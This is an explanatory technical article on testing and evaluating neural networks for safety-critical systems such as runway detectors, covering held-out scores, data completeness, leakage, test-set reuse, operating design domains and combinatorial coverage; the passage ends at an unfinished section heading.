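# Performance bounds and acceptable operating regions in the test and evaluation of neural networks

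## Held-out validation and systematic test and evaluation

Test and evaluation of neural networks determines how well a trained network performs, under which conditions, and whether that is good enough for the job. It matters most when the network is part of a physical system such as an aircraft, a car or a sensor, because conditions of use vary widely and a mistake can kill people. The subject draws on machine learning, statistics and the much older practice of testing aircraft and software. People from these fields sometimes mean different things by "testing", which causes a lot of confusion.

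An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by adjustable numbers, the weights $w_i$, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve $g$:

$$y = g\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the result, such as a label for a picture. A training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them over many rounds to reduce the error on examples with known right answers. A network with enough weights can fit its examples closely, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training.

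The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers set aside a test set, typically 10 to 30 percent of the data, and do not use it until the end. They use the rest for training and validation. The algorithm fits the weights to the training data, and the developers use the score on the validation data to choose settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the number of layers. They often use k-fold cross-validation, in which they split the non-test data into k parts, train on all but one, score on the one left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With 10,000 pictures, a test set of 2,000 and five folds, each round trains on 6,400 pictures and validates on 1,600. Once the validation score stops improving, the developers train a last time on all 8,000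 and score the result on the 2,000 test pictures.

Held-out validation is this scoring of a trained network on a part of the collected data that stayed out of training. The result is usually an average. If $c_i$ is 1 when the network gets the i-th of n held-out examples right and 0 when it does not, the accuracy is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Under it, developers and testers share the ordinary test set, but testers also hold an independent test set that developers never see. This independent set shares no items with the other sets and must include both examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. The ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training data, so a good score on it is weak evidence of performance on any other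 population.

### Developmental and operational testing

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes the Department of the Air Force's (DAF) traditional approach to test and evaluation, which predates the use of neural networks to fly aircraft. In this approach, testing means collecting data, and evaluation means analysing the data and comparing expected with actual performance to inform a decision. Developmental testing runs alongside design and checks components and whole systems against their technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative users can carry out the mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to real use. For aircraft, these were separate phases, and a system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing.

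The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI. Conditions change after a network enters service, its owners retrain it, and each retrained version needs a new evaluation. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes another difficulty. The contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers test in turn, with different aims and degrees of realism. The government may also have no access to the contractor's training data. Both problems make it hard to combine evidence across phases.

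### "How often is it right?" and "Where is it good enough?"

A held-out score estimates how often a system is right on data like the held-out set, but an engineer who has to approve the system for use needs to know where it is good enough. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, trace this difference to two professions. Machine-learning engineers try to maximise performance on representative datasets, while test engineers try to establish that a system behaves as expected and meets its users' requirements. In practice, they observe, both use much the same metrics. They also note that conventional software has to pass every test case, whereas a learned system passes if its overall score exceeds a threshold chosen by the practitioner. Because that threshold applies only to the overall score, a system can pass even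 if its failures are all concentrated in one region of its inputs.

An invented example makes this concrete. A company trains a network to find the runway in pictures from a forward-facing camera while an aircraft approaches in daylight. Three measurable conditions look likely to affect performance, and engineers call such conditions operating variables:

| Operating variable | Range | Meaning of the low end |
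|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | Almost there |
| Sun angle, between the camera's line of sight and the sun | 0 to 180 degrees | Camera looks straight into the sun |
| Visibility | 5 to 20 km | Haze |

The stated ranges and combinations in which the designers intend the system to work make up its operational design domain, or ODD.

Write $z$ for one combination of distance, sun angle and visibility. The performance surface $p(z)$ is the probability that the network correctly finds the runway in a picture taken under conditions $z$. It has to be a probability, because the same three values fit a great many pictures: wet asphalt and dry, fresh paint and worn, a runway among fields and a runway beside a motorway. If $q(z)$ describes how often each combination turns up in the collected data, a random held-out sample gives, on average,

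$$E[\hat A] = \int p(z)\,q(z)\,dz$$

Suppose the network finds the runway 99 percent of the time when visibility exceeds 10 km and 70 percent of the time when it does not. If the company's flying schedule made 90 percent of its pictures clear, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 96.1 percent. A schedule that made half the pictures hazy would alone lower the same network's expected score to 84.5 percent.

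Held-out validation is selective in this sense because it tests only the points that data collection supplied, in the proportions it supplied them. Choosing the held-out points at random does not correct this, since they still follow the distribution $q$ of the collected data, and the score gives no information about performance where $q$ is zero.

Seif and colleagues built a system that detects people and vehicles in drone video and measured its performance with the usual F1 score, a single number that combines missed and false detections. They then drew a heatmap of the places where the system had missed an object or put it in the wrong position. Most of the errors lay near the boundaries, a pattern they could not have found from an F1 score.

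### Sound data and complete data

*Definitions and Perspectives*, another chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study (2023), defines two terms that help describe this problem. A data sample is sound if it is a legitimate example of the input, and data are complete to the extent that the samples cover the input space. Ten thousand correctly labeled photographs of real runways, all taken on clear afternoons, are sound but badly incomplete because they omit other weather and times of day.

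The committee calls completeness distinctly more difficult than soundness. A reviewer can check soundness by inspecting each picture and its label, but can't inspect a picture that is missing. The real world is also too varied and changeable for any single dataset to hold every scenario. Rare events are hard to record, and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. Developers fill gaps with synthetic data or expert knowledge, though the committee warns that identifying the gaps can be very hard.

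No dataset can be complete in the literal sense of containing every possible input. Even a small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{9864}$ possible versions, nearly all of them meaningless static. A usable definition of completeness needs a shorter description of the world, such as the three variables in the runway example, and a measure of how much of that description the data cover. This measure of coverage is only as good as the choice of variables. If wet asphalt confuses the network and nobody listed wetness as a variable, the data can look complete without revealing the problem.

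The committee was writing about training data, but the point applies equally to the test set, which is usually drawn from the same collection and so has the same gaps.

### Two words with two meanings

"Validation" is the worse offender. To a machine-learning developer it means scoring on a split of the data in order to tune the network. To a systems engineer it means showing that a product is fit for its intended use, and engineers traditionally pair it with verification, which checks a product against its specification. The Department of Defense guidebook uses both senses: its account of training has validation data, and its glossary defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for a specific intended use. A company that announces a runway detector "validated at 96 percent" has probably reported a held-out score. An aviation authority could easily hear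 a claim that the detector is safe to land with. (The developers' own vocabulary adds a wrinkle, since the final held-out score normally comes from the test set and not from the validation set.)

The word "partition" is also ambiguous, though less noticeably. In the guidebook, partitioning means separating a dataset into training, validation and test portions. Software testers also use the word for dividing the domain of possible inputs into classes that they expect to behave differently. For example, dividing each of the three runway variables into three levels gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells, one of which is "far away, facing the sun, in haze".

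The two operations have nearly opposite aims. The guidebook tells teams to check that the portions of a dataset are statistically similar, whereas cells are useful because they differ. A cell can also be empty. If the company never flew towards the sun in haze, the cell for those conditions contains none of the 10,000 pictures, and therefore none of the 2,000 test pictures. Reshuffling the dataset will not reveal this gap.

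### NASA's version of the problem in 2002

A decade before deep networks became dominant in computer vision, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) described how NASA might check neural networks for use in flight. Its example was an experimental F-15B whose control system was meant to keep the aircraft flyable after damage, such as a stuck rudder. A network with fixed weights supplied the stability coefficients, which describe how the aircraft responds to changes in its attitude and control surfaces. The network consisted of sub-networks with three to five inputs each, among them Mach number, altitude and angle of attack.

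The report warns that a low mean squared error does not show that a network has learned adequately over its whole training envelope. It therefore recommends training data that cover the entire domain and a separate test set that covers the full range of every input. Its sample requirements allow a maximum error of at most 15 percent and a mean error under 5 percent.

The test points in the sample data were chosen with some care. One of the angles takes the values 0, 2, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees in the training table and the midpoints 1, 3.5, 6.25 and 8.75 degrees in the test table, so the network has to interpolate. A random split of the training table would have tested that angle only at the original five values.

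NASA's engineers also limited the network's operating region. They trained it for Mach 0.2 to 1.6 and altitudes of 5,000 to 50,000 feet, and the software replaced any input beyond a limit with the limit itself. When some sub-networks gave large errors or grew too big, the engineers shrank the envelope to exclude the troublesome parts. This is sensible, and it makes the record of the final envelope part of the safety case. However, the report says that no data exist on which networks had reduced envelopes. It also says that nobody had yet developed standard methods for verifying and validating neural networks, even those with fixed weights.

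Mackall and colleagues had an easier task in one respect than the makers of a runway detector, because their operating variables were the network's own inputs and a detailed simulation of the aircraft could give the correct output at any point they chose. A runway detector's inputs are pixels, which distance, sun angle and visibility only partly determine. Many different images are therefore still possible after a tester fixes all three.

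### Bounds and the acceptable operating region

Testers cannot observe the runway detector's performance surface directly. They can only narrow down what it might be, in two quite different ways.

A statistical bound is a limit on error that holds with a stated confidence, under stated assumptions about sampling. Suppose testers take 100 pictures in one of the 27 cells and the network finds the runway in all of them. If its true success rate in the cell were $p$, the probability of a perfect run would be $p^{100}$, which is below 5 percent when $p$ is below $0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.970$. The testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the network succeeds at least 97.0 percent of the time in that cell. This assumes that the pictures are independent and drawn as they would occur in use, so a hundred consecutive frames from a single approach would not qualify.

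A proven bound is a limit on a network's output or error that holds, by mathematical proof, for every input in a defined set. For the runway detector, it might be that the network still reports a runway when the brightness of each pixel in a particular picture changes by up to 1 percent, in any pattern. The proof involves no sampling or confidence level, but it requires a precisely defined set of inputs. Small changes in brightness are easy to define this way, while "every picture of a runway in haze" is not.

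The acceptable operating region is the part of the ODD where testers have shown that performance meets the requirement at the required confidence. If the runway detector must achieve 95 percent success at 95 percent confidence, the cell with 100 successes in 100 pictures is in the region. A cell with 50 successes in 50 is not, because the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 94.2 percent. The region therefore depends on the amount of testing as well as on the network, and an untested cell stays outside it however well the network might perform there. Acceptance rules, a separate matter, cover who sets the requirement and why.

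The Department of Defense guidebook gives reasons for caution about treating this region as a solid block with a clear edge, like an aircraft's flight envelope. Inside the envelope, an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near Mach 1. Many learned models have no comparable theory. A small change in input can cause a sudden change in output, and unacceptable performance can occur intermittently throughout the space of conditions instead of being concentrated at its edges. A statistical bound for a cell applies to the average over that cell, so even a cell in the acceptable region may contain particular sun angles or runways at which the detector reliably fails.

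## What a held-out score shows and what it hides

Suppose the runway detector finds the runway in 1,922 of its 2,000 test pictures, a held-out score of 96.1 percent. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the unknown quantity that such a score estimates, and the estimate itself, in terms of errors:

$$L_{\mathcal D}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathbb I[f(x)\neq y]\big],\qquad L_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb I[f(x)\neq y]$$

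Here $f$ is the network, $x$ a picture, $y$ the right answer, and $\mathbb I$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the error rate over the whole distribution $\mathcal D$ of pictures, which nobody can observe. $L_S$ is the error rate on the test set $S$, here 3.9 percent. For an accuracy $\hat A$ measured on $n$ pictures, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$\hat A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n}}$$

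which gives 95.3 to 96.9 percent for the runway detector.

This interval assumes that the test pictures were drawn independently from the same distribution as the pictures in actual use, and that the test set did not guide development. It accounts only for chance in which pictures were drawn, so it does not widen when one of these assumptions is false.

Independence fails for video, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, has 3,769 validation frames, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) traces them to only 45 drives. If pictures come in groups of $m$, and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ pictures carry about as much information as

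$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Let the 2,000 runway pictures come from 40 complete approaches of 50 pictures each, with a correlation of 0.2. They are then worth about 185 independent pictures, and the interval widens from ±0.8 to ±2.8 percentage points.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training process. Keeping all frames from an approach in the same set, as above, prevents one kind of leakage. If individual frames were split at random, nearly every approach would have frames in both the training and test sets, and the network could score well by memorizing how a particular runway looked in a training frame taken a second earlier.

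Many researchers split their data without grouping related examples. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of waste-image recognition. Twenty split the data image by image with no grouping, nine did not describe the split, and none kept all images of the same physical object on one side of it, so the same bottle could appear in both the training and test sets.

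Overlap between training and test data can inflate a held-out score by widely varying amounts. In online mapping, a network draws a local road map from a vehicle's current sensor readings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that over 80 percent of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, lie within 5 metres of a training sample. When the splits were geographically separate, some methods scored over 45 points lower in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

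Other researchers looked for the same inflation and found little. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of data-centre hardware in 24 classes, defines the leakage rate as the share of test images that have a near-duplicate in training. A random split would have given a rate of 75 percent. When its developers raised the rate from 0 to 37 percent, accuracy against human labels rose by less than 0.1 points. Accuracy against machine-made labels rose by 3 points, because a network that had memorised a duplicate also reproduced the duplicate's label, right or wrong. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a collection of laser scans of city streets, the best model scored 71.29 on scenes that did not overlap with training and 71.28 on the full test set.

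The difference may come from how much memorising the training data helps with each task. Two vehicles 5 metres apart need almost the same road map, so a network that recognises the place can reuse most of a map it learned in training. Recognising a hard drive depends much less on having seen that photograph before. Testers who suspect leakage can, with almost no extra work, score the non-overlapping part of the test set separately, as the BhopalMLS team did.

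### Repeated use of the test set

Developers can also leak information from a test set by using it to choose a model. Suppose a team trains 100 runway detectors that all have a true accuracy of 96.1 percent, scores each on the same 2,000 pictures, and keeps the best. If the sampling errors are independent, the winner's score will average about 97.2 percent, even though that detector is no better than the other 99.

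Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how leakage affects AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds inflated it by 0.045. Rescaling the data before splitting it, a mistake that textbooks warn about, changed AUC by at most 0.005. The inflation from choosing seeds disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows. Roth leaves open whether effects of this size also occur with image data.

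In 2019, Recht and colleagues carried out the best-known check on test-set reuse in image recognition. They studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs whose test images researchers had tuned networks against for almost a decade. The team built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and following the original labeling procedures as closely as it could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 images, the 95 percent interval is at most about ±1 point, so chance could not explain that drop.

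To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error $L_S$ and the new error $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{reuse}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{changed distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

If reuse of the test set had been the main cause of the drop in accuracy, later networks, which had more tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, they gained more. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the networks barely changed. Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that reuse inflated scores, but this pattern suggests otherwise. Reuse could still have inflated every network's score by the same amount.

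A changed distribution fits the results better. The team had asked paid workers which candidate images belonged to a class, and recorded the share who selected each image. It then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all with manually checked labels:

| Average share of workers selecting the image | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
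| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A decision about how many workers must agree therefore moved the score by 14 points without any change to the networks.

Later work explains much of the drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured the selection shares and corrected a statistical bias in the matching, which left about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found another cause. About 48 percent of the new images show more than one thing that ImageNet has a label for, compared with 16 percent of the old ones, but the usual scoring accepts only one label. Across 315 networks, the drop was 6 to 14 points under that scoring and 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. The new test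 set was therefore harder partly because of how people had selected and graded its images, which is still a problem for anyone who treats a held-out score as a fixed property of a network.

The reassuring finding about reuse may not extend to richer feedback. A common explanation for the finding is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the current best score, which reveals little about individual test items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like. In the worst case, the test-set size needed for $k$ submissions grows like $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but like $\sqrt k$ if the number of criteria itself grows like $\log k$.

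Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. When the feedback was a single overall score, the attacker's final system ranked first on the reused test items but not on fresh ones in 49 percent of trials. When the feedback covered several tasks, this happened in 95 percent. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, a team that receives a separate score for each of the 27 runway cells after every round of training is also getting multiple scores as feedback, which is a good reason for the independent test set that the Department of Defense manual requires.

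### A changed mix of conditions

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the effect haze had on the runway detector's score can mislead acceptance testers. In its example, a network recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. The supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90 percent accuracy, and the customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures.

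| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester's score is 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 95 = 94 percent, and the second's is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 95 = 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the true figure is 0.429 × 85 + 0.571 × 95, or 90.7 percent. One tester would accept the network and the other would reject it, even though both labeled every picture correctly. Their confidence intervals, about 92.5 to 95.5 percent and 83.8 to 88.2 percent, both miss the true figure. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must appear in the proportions of actual use, and proposes a probabilistic model of the ODD to supply those proportions.

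More held-out data will not correct an error estimate if the data keep over-representing the same conditions. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (Burt, Shen and Broderick, 2024) proves this for predictions at particular places, such as sea temperatures on a map grid that scientists check against readings from boats and buoys. Suppose 90 percent of the readings come from coastal water, where the predictions are off by 0.3 degrees on average, and 10 percent from open ocean, where they are off by 0.8. The held-out estimate of the average error is 0.35 degrees. If 90 percent of the map is open ocean, the true average is 0.75. Ten times as many readings in the same proportions would still give 0.35.

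The formula is flawed because it averages the errors at the validation sites without accounting for where people want predictions. Burt and colleagues show that the estimate can remain wrong even when validation sites fill the region arbitrarily densely. They instead estimate the error at each place of interest from its $k$ nearest validation sites. A small $k$ makes the estimate sensitive to noisy readings, while a large $k$ brings in distant sites where the error may differ. They choose $k$ by minimising a bound on the total estimation error, calculated from the actual locations, and prove that the resulting estimate converges to the true error.

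The proof assumes that the expected error changes gradually, so that its values at two places differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. This assumption is reasonable for much of oceanography, but testers would have to justify it for a neural network whose output can change abruptly between similar inputs.

### Weak subgroups

Even with the right mix, an average error rate only loosely limits the error rate within any one group of inputs. If the overall error rate is $e$ and a group makes up a share $w$ of the test set, the error rate within that group can be as high as $e/w$, capped at 1. The runway detector's error rate is 3.9 percent, so it could fail on every picture in a group that makes up 3.9 percent of the test set.

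*E-Waste-Bench* reports a real but less extreme case. One of its networks classified 64.3 percent of all test images correctly, but its accuracy was 84.7 percent on 297 product-catalogue pictures and 42.1 percent on 178 photographs from marketplaces and auctions. The uncertainty on the lower figure is about ±7 points, too small to explain the gap. The auction photographs are also the closest in the dataset to hardware as it leaves service, which is what a recycler would want to sort.

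Testers can find such groups only if they have recorded what distinguishes them. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in a driving simulator, which supplies this information automatically. The researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene and scored the network at each position. The network detected nearby pedestrians better, but its performance also differed between left and right, so distance was not the only influence. The institute warns that grouping by a single variable can mislead, since poor performance at one location may come from location, contrast and partial obstruction acting together.

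### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data rarely determine a single network. Suppose every runway in the company's pictures has its approach lights on. One network might learn to find the tarmac and another to find the lights, and both could score 96.1 percent. At an airport with broken lights, only the first would work, and no analysis of the existing test pictures would tell the two apart. Researchers call this underspecification. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021), citing a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, names it as a cause of poor performance in conditions that differ from training and testing.

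Anzaku and colleagues built a new test by pasting two to nine cut-out objects onto each black background, then measured how well networks ranked all the correct labels. Two networks that had scored 88.6 and 88.5 percent on ImageNet scored 67.9 and 74.5 on these images. A network ranked 81st on ImageNet came tenth on the new test.

Sometimes the difference is already present in the test data and the average cancels it out. In *E-Waste-Bench*, a general-purpose model called Qwen3.5 and a specially trained network scored 66.2 and 65.0 percent overall. Qwen3.5 was better at naming hardware within the 24 classes, by 77.9 to 73.0 percent. On images that belonged to none of the classes, it recognised this only 22.1 percent of the time, against 35.2 for the other. A recycler with many unfamiliar parts might reasonably prefer the network with the lower score. (These two models differ in design and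 training, so they illustrate the consequence of relying on one score more than they demonstrate underspecification in the narrow sense.)

### Ranking networks

Held-out validation is still the sensible first step. Once a company has labeled its test images, it can score another network without flying and reject a bad one the same day.

Test scores often rank systems correctly even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. In the ImageNet experiment, networks lost 11 to 14 points but mostly kept their places. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares rankings of AI agents on public and held-out tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.87. Ignoring ties, about 94 percent of pairs came out in the same order. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average.

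Rankings can change when the test set changes. When the online-mapping researchers properly separated their training and test locations, they also reached different conclusions about which design choices worked. Even a stable ranking is not enough for approval. If a customer had required 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet-style pictures, the best network of 2019 would have passed on the old test set and failed on the new one, despite ranking near the top on both.

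### Reweighting the score for new conditions

Testers can repair a wrong mix if they have kept separate results for each condition. The cat-and-dog testers needed only to multiply their two success rates by Germany's actual proportions. In general, if $\hat a(c)$ is the measured success rate in condition $c$ and $p_O(c)$ is the share of that condition in the new operating domain, the forecast is

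$$\hat A_O=\sum_c p_O(c)\,\hat a(c)$$

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, tested a network on a simulated task in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The trials varied in the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 trials spread evenly over the ranges of these variables, the network succeeded in 90.35 percent, failed harmlessly in 4.18 percent and hit the obstacle in 5.47 percent. The researchers divided each range into ten parts, making 1,000 cells, and calculated the three rates in each cell. They then forecast the overall rates for four new mixes of conditions, some of them concentrated where the failures had occurred. Every forecast came within 2 percentage points of the result of 100,000 new trials.

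The robot was an easier case because the three variables described its world completely. Street photographs are harder, so in the 2021 study O'Brien and colleagues chose a few informative variables to predict recall, the share of actual pedestrians that an existing detector would find. Using 10,000 labeled images from US roads, they ranked variables by how much each revealed about the detector's failures, minus its overlap with the variables already chosen. They then repeatedly split the test data in half and used one half to predict the detector's recall on the other. Three variables gave the smallest error: image brightness, type of street, and whether the pedestrian was in the road. Adding more made the predictions worse because too many combinations of values had no data.

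This left 60 combinations. The researchers used them to forecast recall in four new domains, such as "night, large groups", drawn from 70,000 other images in the same collection. The forecasts were within 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians off the road and within 5 for pedestrians in the road, while actual recall ranged from 47 to 87 percent. In the doctoral thesis *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien (2022) compares these forecasts with the plain test average, which gives the same forecast for every domain. Because actual recall varied by 40 points, any single forecast must be wrong by at least 20 points in at least one case.

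Reweighting assumes that the success rate within each condition stays the same in the new domain, which can fail when something outside the listed variables changes. On two datasets from other cameras and places, the pedestrian forecasts were off by about 10 points, too low for one and too high for the other. The overestimate is the dangerous error, and nothing in the original test data would have revealed it.

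A forecast is also uncertain when some conditions have few test pictures. Suppose the runway company has only 20 pictures in haze, with 14 successes, and wants a forecast for an airport where 60 percent of approaches are hazy. The estimated success rate in haze is 70 percent, give or take 20 points, and this alone makes the forecast uncertain by 12 points either way.

$\hat a(c)$ is undefined for a condition with no data. The robot study required at least one trial in every cell. The pedestrian study counted each untested combination as certain failure. This contributed to slightly low forecasts for people in the road, because the test set contained only 484 of them, compared with 11,169 people elsewhere.

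Suppose that half of the approaches at a new airport are clear, 40 percent are hazy with the sun out of the way, and 10 percent are hazy with the camera facing the sun. If the runway detector succeeds on 99 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, those groups contribute 0.5 × 99 + 0.4 × 70, or 77.5 points, to its overall success rate. The company has no pictures facing the sun in haze, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 77.5 to 87.5 percent, and reweighting the existing pictures cannot narrow that range.

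## Describing the conditions of use as a space that can be tested

The runway company could tell that it had no pictures taken facing the sun in haze only because someone had already divided the conditions of use into cells. That division takes several decisions, and careless ones can hide a gap or produce thousands of cells for conditions that no aircraft will ever meet.

### The whole system and its machine-learning part

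The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes conditions of use at two levels in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). A company seeking approval first writes down who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios. From this, the company defines the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system must work. It then refines the OD into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part alone. The ODD needs more detail because it also guides the collection of training and test data.

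Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry instead uses "ODD" for the system-level description. The term can therefore refer to the description of an entire car in one document and of a single network in another.

One of EASA's worked examples is a real runway detector that Daedalean built for small aircraft landing in daylight. Its network receives 512 by 512 pixel colour images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The main variables in the OD are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, which are properties of the image rather than the flight.

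The ranges can differ as well. If the network performs well enough only when visibility exceeds 8 km, its designers can narrow its ODD to those conditions, even if the aircraft has to land in 5 km visibility. The pilot or another instrument must then handle visibility between 5 and 8 km. Occasionally designers make a range wider in the ODD than in the OD to improve performance. For instance, they might train on runways 6 km away to get reliable results at 5 km. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue for comment, which covers more techniques and more autonomous systems.

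### Dividing the runway example into cells

A condition belongs on the list of operating variables if it could change performance and somebody can record it for every picture. EASA wants experts on both the aircraft system and the network to review the variables, their ranges and the links between them. The runway company could keep distance, sun angle and visibility, and add the sun's height above the horizon, since a low sun casts long shadows across the tarmac.

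| Operating variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5–1.5 km, 1.5–3 km, 3–5 km |
| Sun angle from the camera's line of sight | 0–30°, 30–90°, 90–180° |
| Visibility | 5–10 km, 10–15 km, 15–20 km |
| Sun's height above the horizon | up to 30°, above 30° |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cells, but some of them are impossible. An aircraft on a normal approach descends at about 3 degrees, so a camera aligned with its path points 3 degrees below the horizon. When the sun is more than 30 degrees above the horizon, it is therefore at least 33 degrees from the line of sight and cannot fall in the 0–30° level. That rules out nine cells, one for each combination of distance and visibility, and leaves 45.

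Geometry can also make a variable unnecessary. Daedalean's list contains altitude, distance and glide slope, but any two of these nearly determine the third. At 5 km on a 3-degree path, the aircraft is about 260 metres above the runway, so a cell that combines this distance and slope with a height of 600 metres would always be empty.

The choice of levels is more a matter of judgement. A sun 5 degrees from the line of sight causes far more glare than one at 28 degrees, yet the table counts both as "facing the sun". Splitting that level would expose a weakness near 5 degrees, but it would also add cells to fill.

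EASA suggests checking a dataset's completeness by counting the data points in each cell, which it calls a hypercube. It sets no universal number of points per cell and says that in most cases the assessment needs extensive expert work.

### Covering pairs instead of cells

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every combination of a few variables occurs somewhere in the tests. A t-way combination consists of $t$ of the variables with one level for each, such as "far away, in haze" for $t=2$. If variable $i$ has $v_i$ levels, the number of t-way combinations and the t-way coverage are

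$$N_t=\sum_{|S|=t}\ \prod_{i\in S}v_i,\qquad C_t=\frac{M_t}{N_t}$$

where $S$ runs over every set of $t$ variables and $M_t$ is the number of combinations that appear in at least one test. Testers leave impossible combinations out of both counts.

Take just two levels each for distance, sun angle and visibility. There are eight cells and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pairs, and four tests can cover all the pairs:

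| Test | Distance | Sun | Visibility | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | ahead | haze | near–ahead, near–haze, ahead–haze |
| 2 | near | behind | clear | near–behind, near–clear, behind–clear |
| 3 | far | ahead | clear | far–ahead, far–clear, ahead–clear |
| 4 | far | behind | haze | far–behind, far–haze, behind–haze |

After three tests, $C_2$ is 9/12, or 75 percent, and after four it is 100 percent. The four tests fill only four of the eight cells, so $C_3$ is 50 percent. The company's existing pictures fill every cell except the two with the sun ahead in haze, so they have a higher $C_3$, at 75 percent, but a lower $C_2$, at 11/12 or 92 percent. The company needs to know about the one missing pair, sun ahead and haze.

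The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Eight variables with three levels each, about the size of Daedalean's list, give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cells but only 28 × 9 = 252 pairs. Each test covers 28 pairs, and 15 well-chosen tests can cover all 252. At 100 pictures per tested cell, the company would need 1,500 pictures instead of 656,100.

However, these tests can miss failures that depend on larger combinations of conditions. A detector that fails only when the runway is far, the sun is ahead and there is haze would pass all four tests in the table.

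### Covering every cell of a collision-avoidance system

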